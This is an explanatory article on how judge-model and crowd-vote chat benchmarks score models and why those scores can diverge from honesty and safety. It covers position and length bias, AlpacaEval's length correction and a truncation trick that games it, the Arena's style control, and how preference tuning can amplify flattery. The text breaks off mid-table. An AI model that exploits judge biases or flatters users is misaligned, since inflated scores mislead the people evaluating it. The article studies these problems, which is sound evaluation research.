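# When chat benchmarks scored by judge models disagree with human safety judgments

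## How chat models are scored and what a safety judgment is

Chat models are language models trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Many requests, such as writing a travel blog post, giving advice before a job interview, or explaining inflation to a five-year-old, have no single right answer to grade against, so developers compare chat models largely by preference. A rater looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. On some public websites, the raters are ordinary users. Elsewhere, the rater is a language model, called a judge model. A judge-scored chat benchmark is a fixed set of prompts paired with a judge model.

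Preferences are also used to train models, so a model is often graded on a signal similar to the one it was trained on. Neither use involves asking anyone directly whether an answer is honest or safe. A model can therefore rise in the rankings while its honesty or its resistance to misuse improves, stays the same or gets worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a general problem of measurement by proxy, in which scores and rewards can improve while the properties they are meant to reflect remain uncertain.

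### One prompt through the procedure

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the use of judge models. In one of its cases, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Vicuna-13B each answered a question about business etiquette in Japan. Both answers are tidy bulleted lists that cover greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining.

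The judge, GPT-4, received the question and both answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". It had instructions to be impartial, ignore the order and length of the answers, and consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It had to write a short comparison and then give a verdict of A, B or a tie.

GPT-4 chose the GPT-3.5 answer, which was shown first, as the more detailed and better organized. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's answer, again for its detail. In both explanations, GPT-4 focused on how many topics an answer covered and did not check whether any of the advice was right.

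This kind of flip is called position bias. In a test made deliberately hard by pairing answers that were nearly alike, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Anthropic's Claude-v1. The cautious remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. Under that rule, the etiquette question is a tie.

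A judge model can also grade a single answer, for example from 1 to 10, or compare answers with a reference solution. A reference matters when answers can be right or wrong. On ten math questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default instructions, and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

Benchmark designers usually turn verdicts into a score by comparing each tested model with one fixed baseline and reporting a win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AlpacaEval does this. The judge model outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities over all prompts, times 100. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three prompts give a win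 rate of 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

### Four benchmarks compared

The best-known preference benchmarks differ in where the prompts come from, whom a model has to beat and who decides.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions that researchers wrote, in eight categories | Other tested models, or none when the judge grades single answers | GPT-4 |
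| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions typical of an early chat demo's users | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from the Arena | An early version of GPT-4 | A judge model such as GPT-4 Turbo |
| The Arena | Whatever visitors type | Another anonymous model | The visitor |

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard by filtering 200,000 prompts from the Arena. They had GPT-4 Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt showed, including specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. They discarded prompts that scored below six, along with low-scoring topics, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topic clusters. Game development and mathematical proofs scored well, while flirty texting scored poorly. The remaining prompts are mostly well-defined technical tasks, which probably give a model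 few occasions to flatter a user or face a dangerous request. The judge writes its own solution before comparing two answers, then states its preference on a five-point scale. It judges each pair with the answers in both orders, giving 1,000 verdicts per model for about $20.

Unlike the other benchmarks, the Arena uses human judges. The research group LMSYS opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor writes a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million. An automatic filter flagged about 3% of the early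 requests as unsafe, so how a model handled them could have had little effect on its overall rating. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that every major lab used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

Designers of automatic benchmarks consider a benchmark good if it predicts users' votes in the Arena at low cost. Li and colleagues compared rankings of 20 models and found a rank correlation with the Arena of 93.2% for Arena-Hard, 91.9% for the length-corrected AlpacaEval and 89.9% for MT-Bench. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard" because internet users may focus more on surface features than on factuality.

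### Turning votes into ratings

Since no visitor sees all the models, the Arena needs a way to place them on one scale. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that analysts also use to rank sports teams. Each chat model gets a number for its strength. If two models have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The strengths that best fit all recorded votes become the ratings. Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings, a purely cosmetic change. For ratings on that scale the site's launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), uses the same curve with base 10. For ratings R and S:

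P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400)).

In a second post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 and Claude 2.1 at 1118. With this 99-point gap, GPT-4 Turbo's expected win share against Claude 2.1 is 1/(1 + 10^(−99/400)), or about 64%, which leaves Claude 2.1 with about 36%. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, so each share includes half of the ties.

Gaps at the top are now much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November 2026 with 1527 points and the model in 22nd place with 1488. A 39-point lead gives the higher-ranked model an expected win share of 56%. Sampling error also matters at this scale. In early September, IT之家 listed the leader at 1507 plus or minus 5, on 27,189 votes, with the runner-up two points behind.

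The formula uses only the differences between models' strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change the result. If all the models became slightly more flattering or slightly less careful at the same time, their ratings could stay the same.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning means training a model to produce answers that raters prefer. It usually takes three steps.

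First, the model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters mark which answer they prefer. The raters may be paid workers, users or a judge model.

Next the developer trains a reward model, a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each answer separately, unlike a judge model that compares two answers, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. Training reuses the Bradley-Terry formula from the Arena, but the players are combinations of prompt and answer instead of chat models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines both uses. If r is the reward model's score, the probability that raters choose answer y over answer z is 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y))). Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as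 probable as possible.

In the last step, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from where it started. When the raters are human, the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It puts a different quantity in the place of r:

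β × log(probability of the answer under the tuned model / its probability under the starting model).

The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting point. Training on a pair of answers directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Both methods use only which answer raters chose, not why they chose it. Suppose that raters who see two answers of equal substance pick the one that opens with a compliment 60% of the time. The formula converts this preference into a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the optimum, tuning multiplies the odds of the complimenting answer by e^(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β is 0.1, a common setting. A model that used to open with a compliment half the time would now do so about 98% of the time. Real training runs stop short of the optimum and real answers differ in more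 than one respect, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters can become near-constant behavior in the model.

Some of this can happen without preference tuning. Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to imitate roughly 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench grade rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small, good set of conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 grades highly, without adding much knowledge.

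### Honesty, calibration and harmlessness

Honesty means not asserting what the model has reason to think false, and not misleading the reader. It is narrower than accuracy, because a model that repeats an error it had no means of spotting is wrong but not dishonest. Testers cannot directly observe what a model has reason to think, so they look for inconsistent answers. They may ask a factual question plainly, then ask it again after the user has voiced a mistaken opinion. A model that answers correctly the first time but agrees with the user the second time is showing sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Another common test, TruthfulQA, uses questions that invite popular misconceptions. It measures truthfulness, which is closely related to honesty.

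Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model attaches 90% confidence to 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A standard summary is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The confidence can be a percentage the model states or the probability it assigns to its answer. Ordinary prose expresses confidence through phrases such as "certainly" and "I think", which someone has to interpret. Measuring calibration also requires knowing which answers are correct, and most of the open-ended prompts in chat benchmarks have no answer key.

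Harmlessness means not giving help or encouragement that leads to harm. Testers usually give a model harmful requests, often disguised, and measure how often it complies. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on this measure, so careful testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. HarmBench and StrongREJECT are two widely used tests of compliance with harmful requests. Ulurmak and Kurban found no single protocol that developers apply consistently across leading models. Organizations differ in the attacks they try, the number of attempts they allow and the judge they use, so two published rates of harmful compliance may not be comparable.

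### Three kinds of judgment

A judge model's preference is its verdict on which of two answers is better, under the instructions it was given. A user's preference is the reply that a person liked more after asking a question. A human safety judgment is the verdict of people asked specifically whether an answer is safe or whether it is honest.

User preferences and human safety judgments can disagree, even though both come from people. Someone who wants reassurance about a bad business plan may vote for the answer that provides it, but might well say yes when asked whether that answer misled the reader. Neither response is a mistake, because the questions are different and only the second requires the person to consider whether the answer is misleading.

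Many safety scores come from judge models rather than people. The judge model reads an answer and decides whether the tested model broke a written rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in AI systems, works this way. So when a model does well on Arena-Hard and badly on a safety test, the disagreement may be between two judge models with different instructions, or even between two uses of the same judge. Calling it a conflict between machine and human judgment requires knowing that people gave the safety verdicts, or at least that someone checked the safety judge against people on similar answers.

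### How often judge models agree with people

The original case for judge models rests on a 2023 comparison by Zheng and colleagues, who collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%. The better-known 85% covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. It excludes those where either one called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

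A judge model doesn't need special insight to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If each rater independently sides with the majority 89% of the time, two raters will agree about 80% of the time, close to the measured 81%. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would match a random rater 89% of the time. A score of 85% fits a judge that follows the majority fairly well and departs from it less often than a single person does. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this reading for text labeling. Replacing individual human labels with a majority vote raised agreement between models and people by 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and pooling the models' labels instead raised it by 0.07.

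Newer studies find that strong judge models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, though this depends on the task. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts grade the same material as its judge models. Measured by kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, the judges scored 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three measures, each within the range found between pairs of experts. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), however, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues found that only the largest and best models of the thirteen they tested aligned reasonably well with people, and even those differed from human-assigned scores by up to five points. They also warn that a judge can have high percentage agreement with people and still assign very different scores, because its errors may all go in the same direction, such as toward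 leniency.

How well a judge matches users' preferences is also a poor guide to whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. *JudgeBench* consists of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, using Arena-Hard's judging instructions, picked the correct answer in 56.57% of them, little better than chance. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o, so the figure is dated, but it shows that a judge could predict users' votes well while barely being able to spot subtle errors.

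None of the 2023 agreement figures concern safety. Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study emphasized helpfulness and largely neglected safety, but they expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with different instructions for the judge. *EUDAIMONIA* provides a small check of that expectation. Six people judged whether model answers broke a given rule, labeling 90 answers in all. They agreed with the judge model 86.7% of the time and with each other 88.9% of the time.

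Even when overall agreement is that close, judge models and people can disagree on the cases that matter. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) compared judge models with people on whether two database entries describe the same thing. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between judge and human scores was between 0.86 and 0.92. Among the pairs that truly matched, it was only 0.23 to 0.41 when the instructions exposed the entries' labels. The judges could tell matches from non-matches, which was enough to produce a high overall correlation. A safety judge could fail in the same way, separating blatantly harmful answers from innocent ones but ranking borderline answers quite differently from people.

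## AlpacaEval and the correction for answer length

Judge models tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer could raise a model's score on early versions of AlpacaEval by telling it to write more. To measure the size of this effect, Dubois and colleagues ran several models on the benchmark three times: once normally, once with an instruction to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The table shows some of the win rates, in percent, before and after the correction they later developed.

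| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in detail rather than briefly raised its raw win rate against its own normal output from 22.9% to 64.3%, without changing the model's knowledge. The effect was also large enough to reorder different models. Claude 2.1 normally scored below Mixtral, but when told to give detail it scored well above Mixtral's normal result.

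AlpacaEval's designers knew that the judge preferred longer answers. They built the benchmark to guide the development of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because human raters showed a similar preference on the same data. That was reasonable for an internal tool, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models' answers as long as the judge would reward. Dubois and colleagues thought human raters would probably have been harder to exploit this way.

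### The regression, term by term

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length, then recalculate the predictions with that difference set to zero.

The statistical model is a logistic regression. It adds up several terms and turns the sum into a probability with the function logistic(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), the same curve that underlies the Arena's ratings. For tested model m, baseline b and prompt x:

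P(judge prefers m) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

- Model term: θ_m − θ_b
- Length term: φ × tanh(d / σ)
- Instruction term: (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term measures how much the judge favors the tested model over the baseline across all prompts, after accounting for the other two terms. The correction is meant to isolate this preference.

In the length term, d is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference over all prompts. The function tanh is almost linear near zero and flattens towards 1, so a second extra paragraph counts for less than the first. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect, and each tested model has its own.

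The instruction term adjusts for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. If GPT-4 Turbo is poor at a certain coding task, most opponents will do well against it there. The number γ_x measures this difficulty, and ψ measures how much a given model's results depend on it. The term does not involve length, but it accounts for variation that would otherwise make the estimate of φ less precise.

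Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard (more than 120). They then fit the remaining parameters for each model separately, using the 805 verdicts on its answers. As a result, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

The correction itself is the last step. The length term becomes zero, the other two stay as they are, and the average of the predicted probabilities is the length-controlled win rate:

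corrected win rate = 100 × average over prompts of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Here is an invented example. Suppose that the model and instruction terms together come to −0.5 on every prompt, which can be thought of as a quality term, that φ is 1, and that the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, the sum is 0.26 and the raw win rate is logistic(0.26), or about 57%. Without the length term the sum is −0.5 and the win rate is about 38%. Extra length had turned a clear loser into a modest winner. Doubling the extra length to two standard deviations would raise the raw win rate only to about 61%, because tanh flattens out. (In real data the length difference varies from prompt to prompt, and the regression needs that variation to estimate φ.)

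The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if one model scores 38% against another, the other scores 62%. Cruder corrections, such as dividing the win rate by answer length, generally lack these properties.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer down to a few characters, except for those that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length. All the losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the correction raised it to 25.9% when it had no safeguard. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, so that the model term has to account for poor results first. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2% and made almost no difference to entries that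 hadn't been manipulated. This is only a partial fix, since the truncated answers still gain 8.5 points over their raw score.

### Rankings before and after

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the verbosity test ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a spread of about 10 points, down from 41. Asking the model for detail now barely raised its score, but asking for brevity still lowered it by eight points. That drop could mean that the correction is incomplete or that the concise answers left out something useful.

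The length correction moved models with short answers up the March 2024 leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places, with its win rate rising from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large also gained. Dubois and colleagues found the biggest losses among preference-tuned open models. Near the top of the table, two systems built on Mistral and one built on Yi-34B each fell eight places. Their answers were 7% to 28% longer than the baseline's. All three used PairRM, a small model that predicts which of two answers raters would prefer, either in training or to pick the best of several drafts.

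Dubois and colleagues call this consistent with the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Their data don't show whether anyone did so on purpose. Preference tuning can lengthen answers without anyone intending it, because it amplifies even mild preferences in the training data.

The main evidence that the correction improves the benchmark is that it increased agreement with the Arena. The Spearman correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 models on both. Spearman correlation compares the positions of the models in two rankings, with 1 meaning identical order. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the conventional 0.05 threshold, so the gain in agreement is less certain than the reduction in sensitivity to length. Two rival corrections reached correlations of 0.95 and 0.96.

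### How far the agreement with users extends

The correlation of 0.98 depends heavily on which models are compared, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that a judge model could replace the Arena's voters. AlpacaEval's leaderboard ranged from GPT-4 Turbo down to systems that won 2% of the time, and two rankings that span such a range will agree about most pairs. Over the 20 models compared in the Arena-Hard paper, the length-corrected AlpacaEval had a correlation of 91.9%.

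A newer test on more closely matched models gave much weaker agreement. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using each model in turn as the baseline. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and compared the 22 resulting rankings with the Arena's ranking of the same models.

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It averaged 0.480, so the judge and the Arena's voters agreed on about 74% of pairs. Agreement was highest with Qwen3 32B as the baseline, at 0.581 (79% of pairs), and lowest with OpenAI's o3, at 0.324 (66%).

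These figures are not directly comparable with 0.98, partly because Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same two rankings. If the underlying scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.67, so the choice of statistic explains some of the gap but far from all of it. The models, prompts and judge also differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues were not testing the length correction, so their results don't show that it fails, but they do show that 0.98 can't be taken as a general measure of how well judge models reproduce users' rankings.

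Results differ between baselines because some baselines separate the other models better than others. The judge ranked o3 first of the 22 models, and on about 500 of the 750 prompts it preferred o3's answer to every other model's. With o3 as the baseline, those prompts are little help in ranking the other models. The mid-ranked o3 Mini was the most informative baseline. On average, two models compared against it got different verdicts on 61% of prompts, while two compared against o3 did so on 45%.

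The choice of baseline also affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a benchmark needs 617 prompts that separate two models to detect reliably that one beats the other on 55% of them. Getting that many takes 1,372 prompts in total with o3 as the baseline. Even with the best baseline it takes about 1,000, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard v2.0.

They recommend using a mid-ranked model as the baseline, and they repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts. AlpacaEval's own baseline was at the top of its leaderboard in March 2024, which their results suggest is a poor position for a baseline. A better baseline would be of limited help, though. When they had DeepSeek-V3 compare every model with every other instead of with a baseline, tau with the Arena was 0.495, barely above the average for a single baseline. Across five judges, the all-pairs tau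 ranged from 0.333 to 0.514. Most of the disagreement with users must come from other sources, such as the judges' preferences or the choice of prompts.

### Style control in the Arena

Human voters like long answers too, and the Arena adopted a similar correction for its own ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced it as "style control". To show how a single rating mixes substance with style, the post describes two hypothetical models, one correct but terse and the other weaker on substance but long-winded and well formatted.

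Style control adds four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists.

P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature, (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value), rescaled to a common spread. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 before rescaling, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02. The regression estimates the four γ coefficients together with the strengths, and the leaderboard reports only the strengths.

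In 2024 the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The length coefficient means that making an answer one standard deviation longer on this scale multiplies its odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale, slightly more than the 39 points that separated first place from 22nd in November 2026.

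The small formatting coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so leaving out either feature can change the estimate for the other.

Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied with it on the harder prompts.

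Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, date the adoption of style control as the leaderboard's default view to May 2025. In their own votes from October 2026, lists carried much more weight than in the 2024 votes. The site has kept adjusting its formula. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes extending it to cover emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site kept ordinary ratings for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to, so Arena added a correction for each bias.

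Style control is mathematically similar to the AlpacaEval correction, but it uses one coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval uses a separate φ for each. The larger difference is that style control adjusts users' votes, whereas the AlpacaEval correction adjusts a judge model's verdicts. Dubois and colleagues could therefore check their result against users' votes, but the Arena has no larger body of votes to check its result against.

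In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) looked for another standard by analyzing about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. On 27 July 2026, switching on style control there moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, though Zilinskas and colleagues point out that they would be relying on prior expectations and other tests.

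So they compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes, including tests of science questions, mathematics and programming. If style control removed a bias and left ability intact, the adjusted ranking should have matched these benchmarks better, but it matched all seven slightly worse. The correlation with the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.717 to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and to 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. The differences for formatting were all within the margin of error, and the broad index didn't cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so we can't tell from this test whether their large moves were right. The results don't support the idea that a style-controlled rating is a purer measure of ability.

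### Length as bias or as information

One explanation for that result is that longer answers are often better. They may contain a missing step, a caveat or an example, and a correction for length also removes some of the credit for these. LMSYS acknowledged this in its original post. An answer to a reasoning question that works through the steps is both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression does not separate the effect of length from the effect of correctness.

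Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide the win rate into two components. "Desirability" doesn't depend on length and includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. In their controlled experiments, length affected the judge's verdicts through information mass. On this account, the judge prefers longer answers because they contain more information.

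Hu and colleagues' remedy, AdapAlpaca, compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer from the same length range. The judge compares answers of similar length directly, so its preference doesn't have to be inferred from a regression. Both approaches aim to remove the effect of length from the comparison. Hu and colleagues mainly change how that effect is interpreted, attributing it to the amount of information in an answer rather than purely to the judge's bias.

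How much information a reader wants depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a longer answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot probably wants a sentence or two. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses these examples to argue against applying one length correction to every prompt. The paper deals with reward models, where a wrong correction does more damage than on a leaderboard because a chat model then learns from the error.

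One study divided pairs of answers into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones and counted how often different reward models picked the answer that people had rejected. The uncorrected reward model was wrong on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones. Two existing methods that suppress length for every prompt cut the error rate on length-neutral pairs to between 37% and 39%, but raised it on length-sensitive pairs to 44% or 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with one method and 58% with the other. A reward model that learned from each prompt how much length should count reached 63%.

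Part of this trade-off arises because Bu and colleagues sorted the data by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by the wording of the question. A reward model that scores long answers higher will therefore tend to do well on one group and badly on the other. The fall in overall accuracy doesn't depend on this sorting. It shows that on their data, mostly answers to factual questions, people's preference for longer answers was partly genuine, and a uniform correction removed some of that genuine preference.

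AlpacaEval's correction can be defended well, because it estimates how two models would compare at equal length and doesn't have to assume that length is worthless. Dubois and colleagues list as a simplifying assumption that this comparison is what people want to know. It is a sensible comparison for a leaderboard, since anyone can make a model more long-winded with a one-line instruction, and that instruction should not change the model's rank. The improved match with the Arena also counts in the correction's favor, because the Arena's ratings at that time still included users' own preference for longer answers.

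The reply is much weaker for training. A developer who tunes a model on a length-neutral reward may get answers that are too short for questions that need detail. Brevity can also reduce accuracy. In the safety benchmark Phare, instructions to be concise made models worse at resisting misinformation. The objection also holds for anyone who reads a corrected win rate as an estimate of which model is more useful in practice, because people receive the answers at their actual length.

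The Compar:IA votes fit a mixture of the two views. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among longer ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the first additions give readers something they need and later ones mostly don't. But the data are observational, and Zilinskas and colleagues say that only an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed could separate bias from quality. Until then, they recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

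The preference for longer answers also doesn't appear in every benchmark. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence through role-play, the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. The raters followed detailed criteria and had to justify each choice, which may have reduced the preference. The median difference in length between the two answers was also only three tokens, so raters usually had little difference to respond to.

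### Truth and harm

Suppose two models each answer a question about the safe dose of a painkiller in 150 words. One gets the dose wrong but sounds more assured, and the judge model prefers it. Because the answers are the same length, the length correction doesn't change this verdict, and the wrong answer helps raise the model's score. The same goes for an answer that flatters the user or explains too much about how to pick a lock. Anything the judge rewards apart from length is counted in the model term, whether or not it deserves the reward.

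Subtracting length leaves what Hu and colleagues call "desirability", which reflects trustworthiness only to the extent that the judge notices errors and marks them down. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this by showing deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and language models. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Correcting for length would remove some of the penalty for being short, but it would not make the raters stricter about facts.

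Comparing the corrected scores with the Arena can't reveal the problem either. Users' votes are only a "silver standard", and if voters and judge models overlook the same mistakes, the correlation between them will still be high.

In principle, developers could add more features to the regression. Dubois and colleagues suggest doing so for other known biases, such as a preference for lists. A program can count lists and headers, but finding false statements requires a person or a reliable system to check the answers. LMSYS also mentions controlling for words that typically appear in refusals, which a program can count too. This would estimate how a model would rate if it used refusal language as often as its opponents. A model that lost votes by declining requests would therefore regain some of those points, whether the requests were dangerous or harmless.

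## Small open models that gained on Arena-Hard after preference tuning

If a judge model overlooks false statements, preference tuning could raise a model's score without making it more accurate, and correcting for length won't help. A direct test is to score a model on a chat benchmark and on questions with known answers, before and after tuning. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, did this with three small open models. Tuning multiplied their Arena-Hard scores by 1.5 to 2.9, while their knowledge scores fell and their safety scores rose.

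Feuer and colleagues list 19 published methods for turning language models into assistants. For eight of them, the main paper reported only results scored by judge models. Abstracts in this literature claimed better reasoning, more accurate answers and less harm, based largely on such scores.

### The models and SOS-Bench

Developers usually train an assistant in two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate example answers, and followed by preference tuning. All three models in the comparison started from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, but differed in their supervised fine-tuning data. One used 330,000 examples from a collection called Tulu, another used 450,000 from Magpie, and the third used 200,000 from UltraChat.

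In the second stage, all three models underwent the same DPO training on about 60,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. The Arena-Hard judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compared each model's answers with those of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Models tuned to GPT-4's preferences could be expected to do well with a judge from the same family, which may explain some of the gain.

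For the other half of the comparison, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style") from 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 questions. Every question has a known right answer, so scoring doesn't require judging which of two answers is better. They sorted the benchmarks into world knowledge, instruction following and safety, and treated these as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

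### Scores before and after DPO

| First-stage data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
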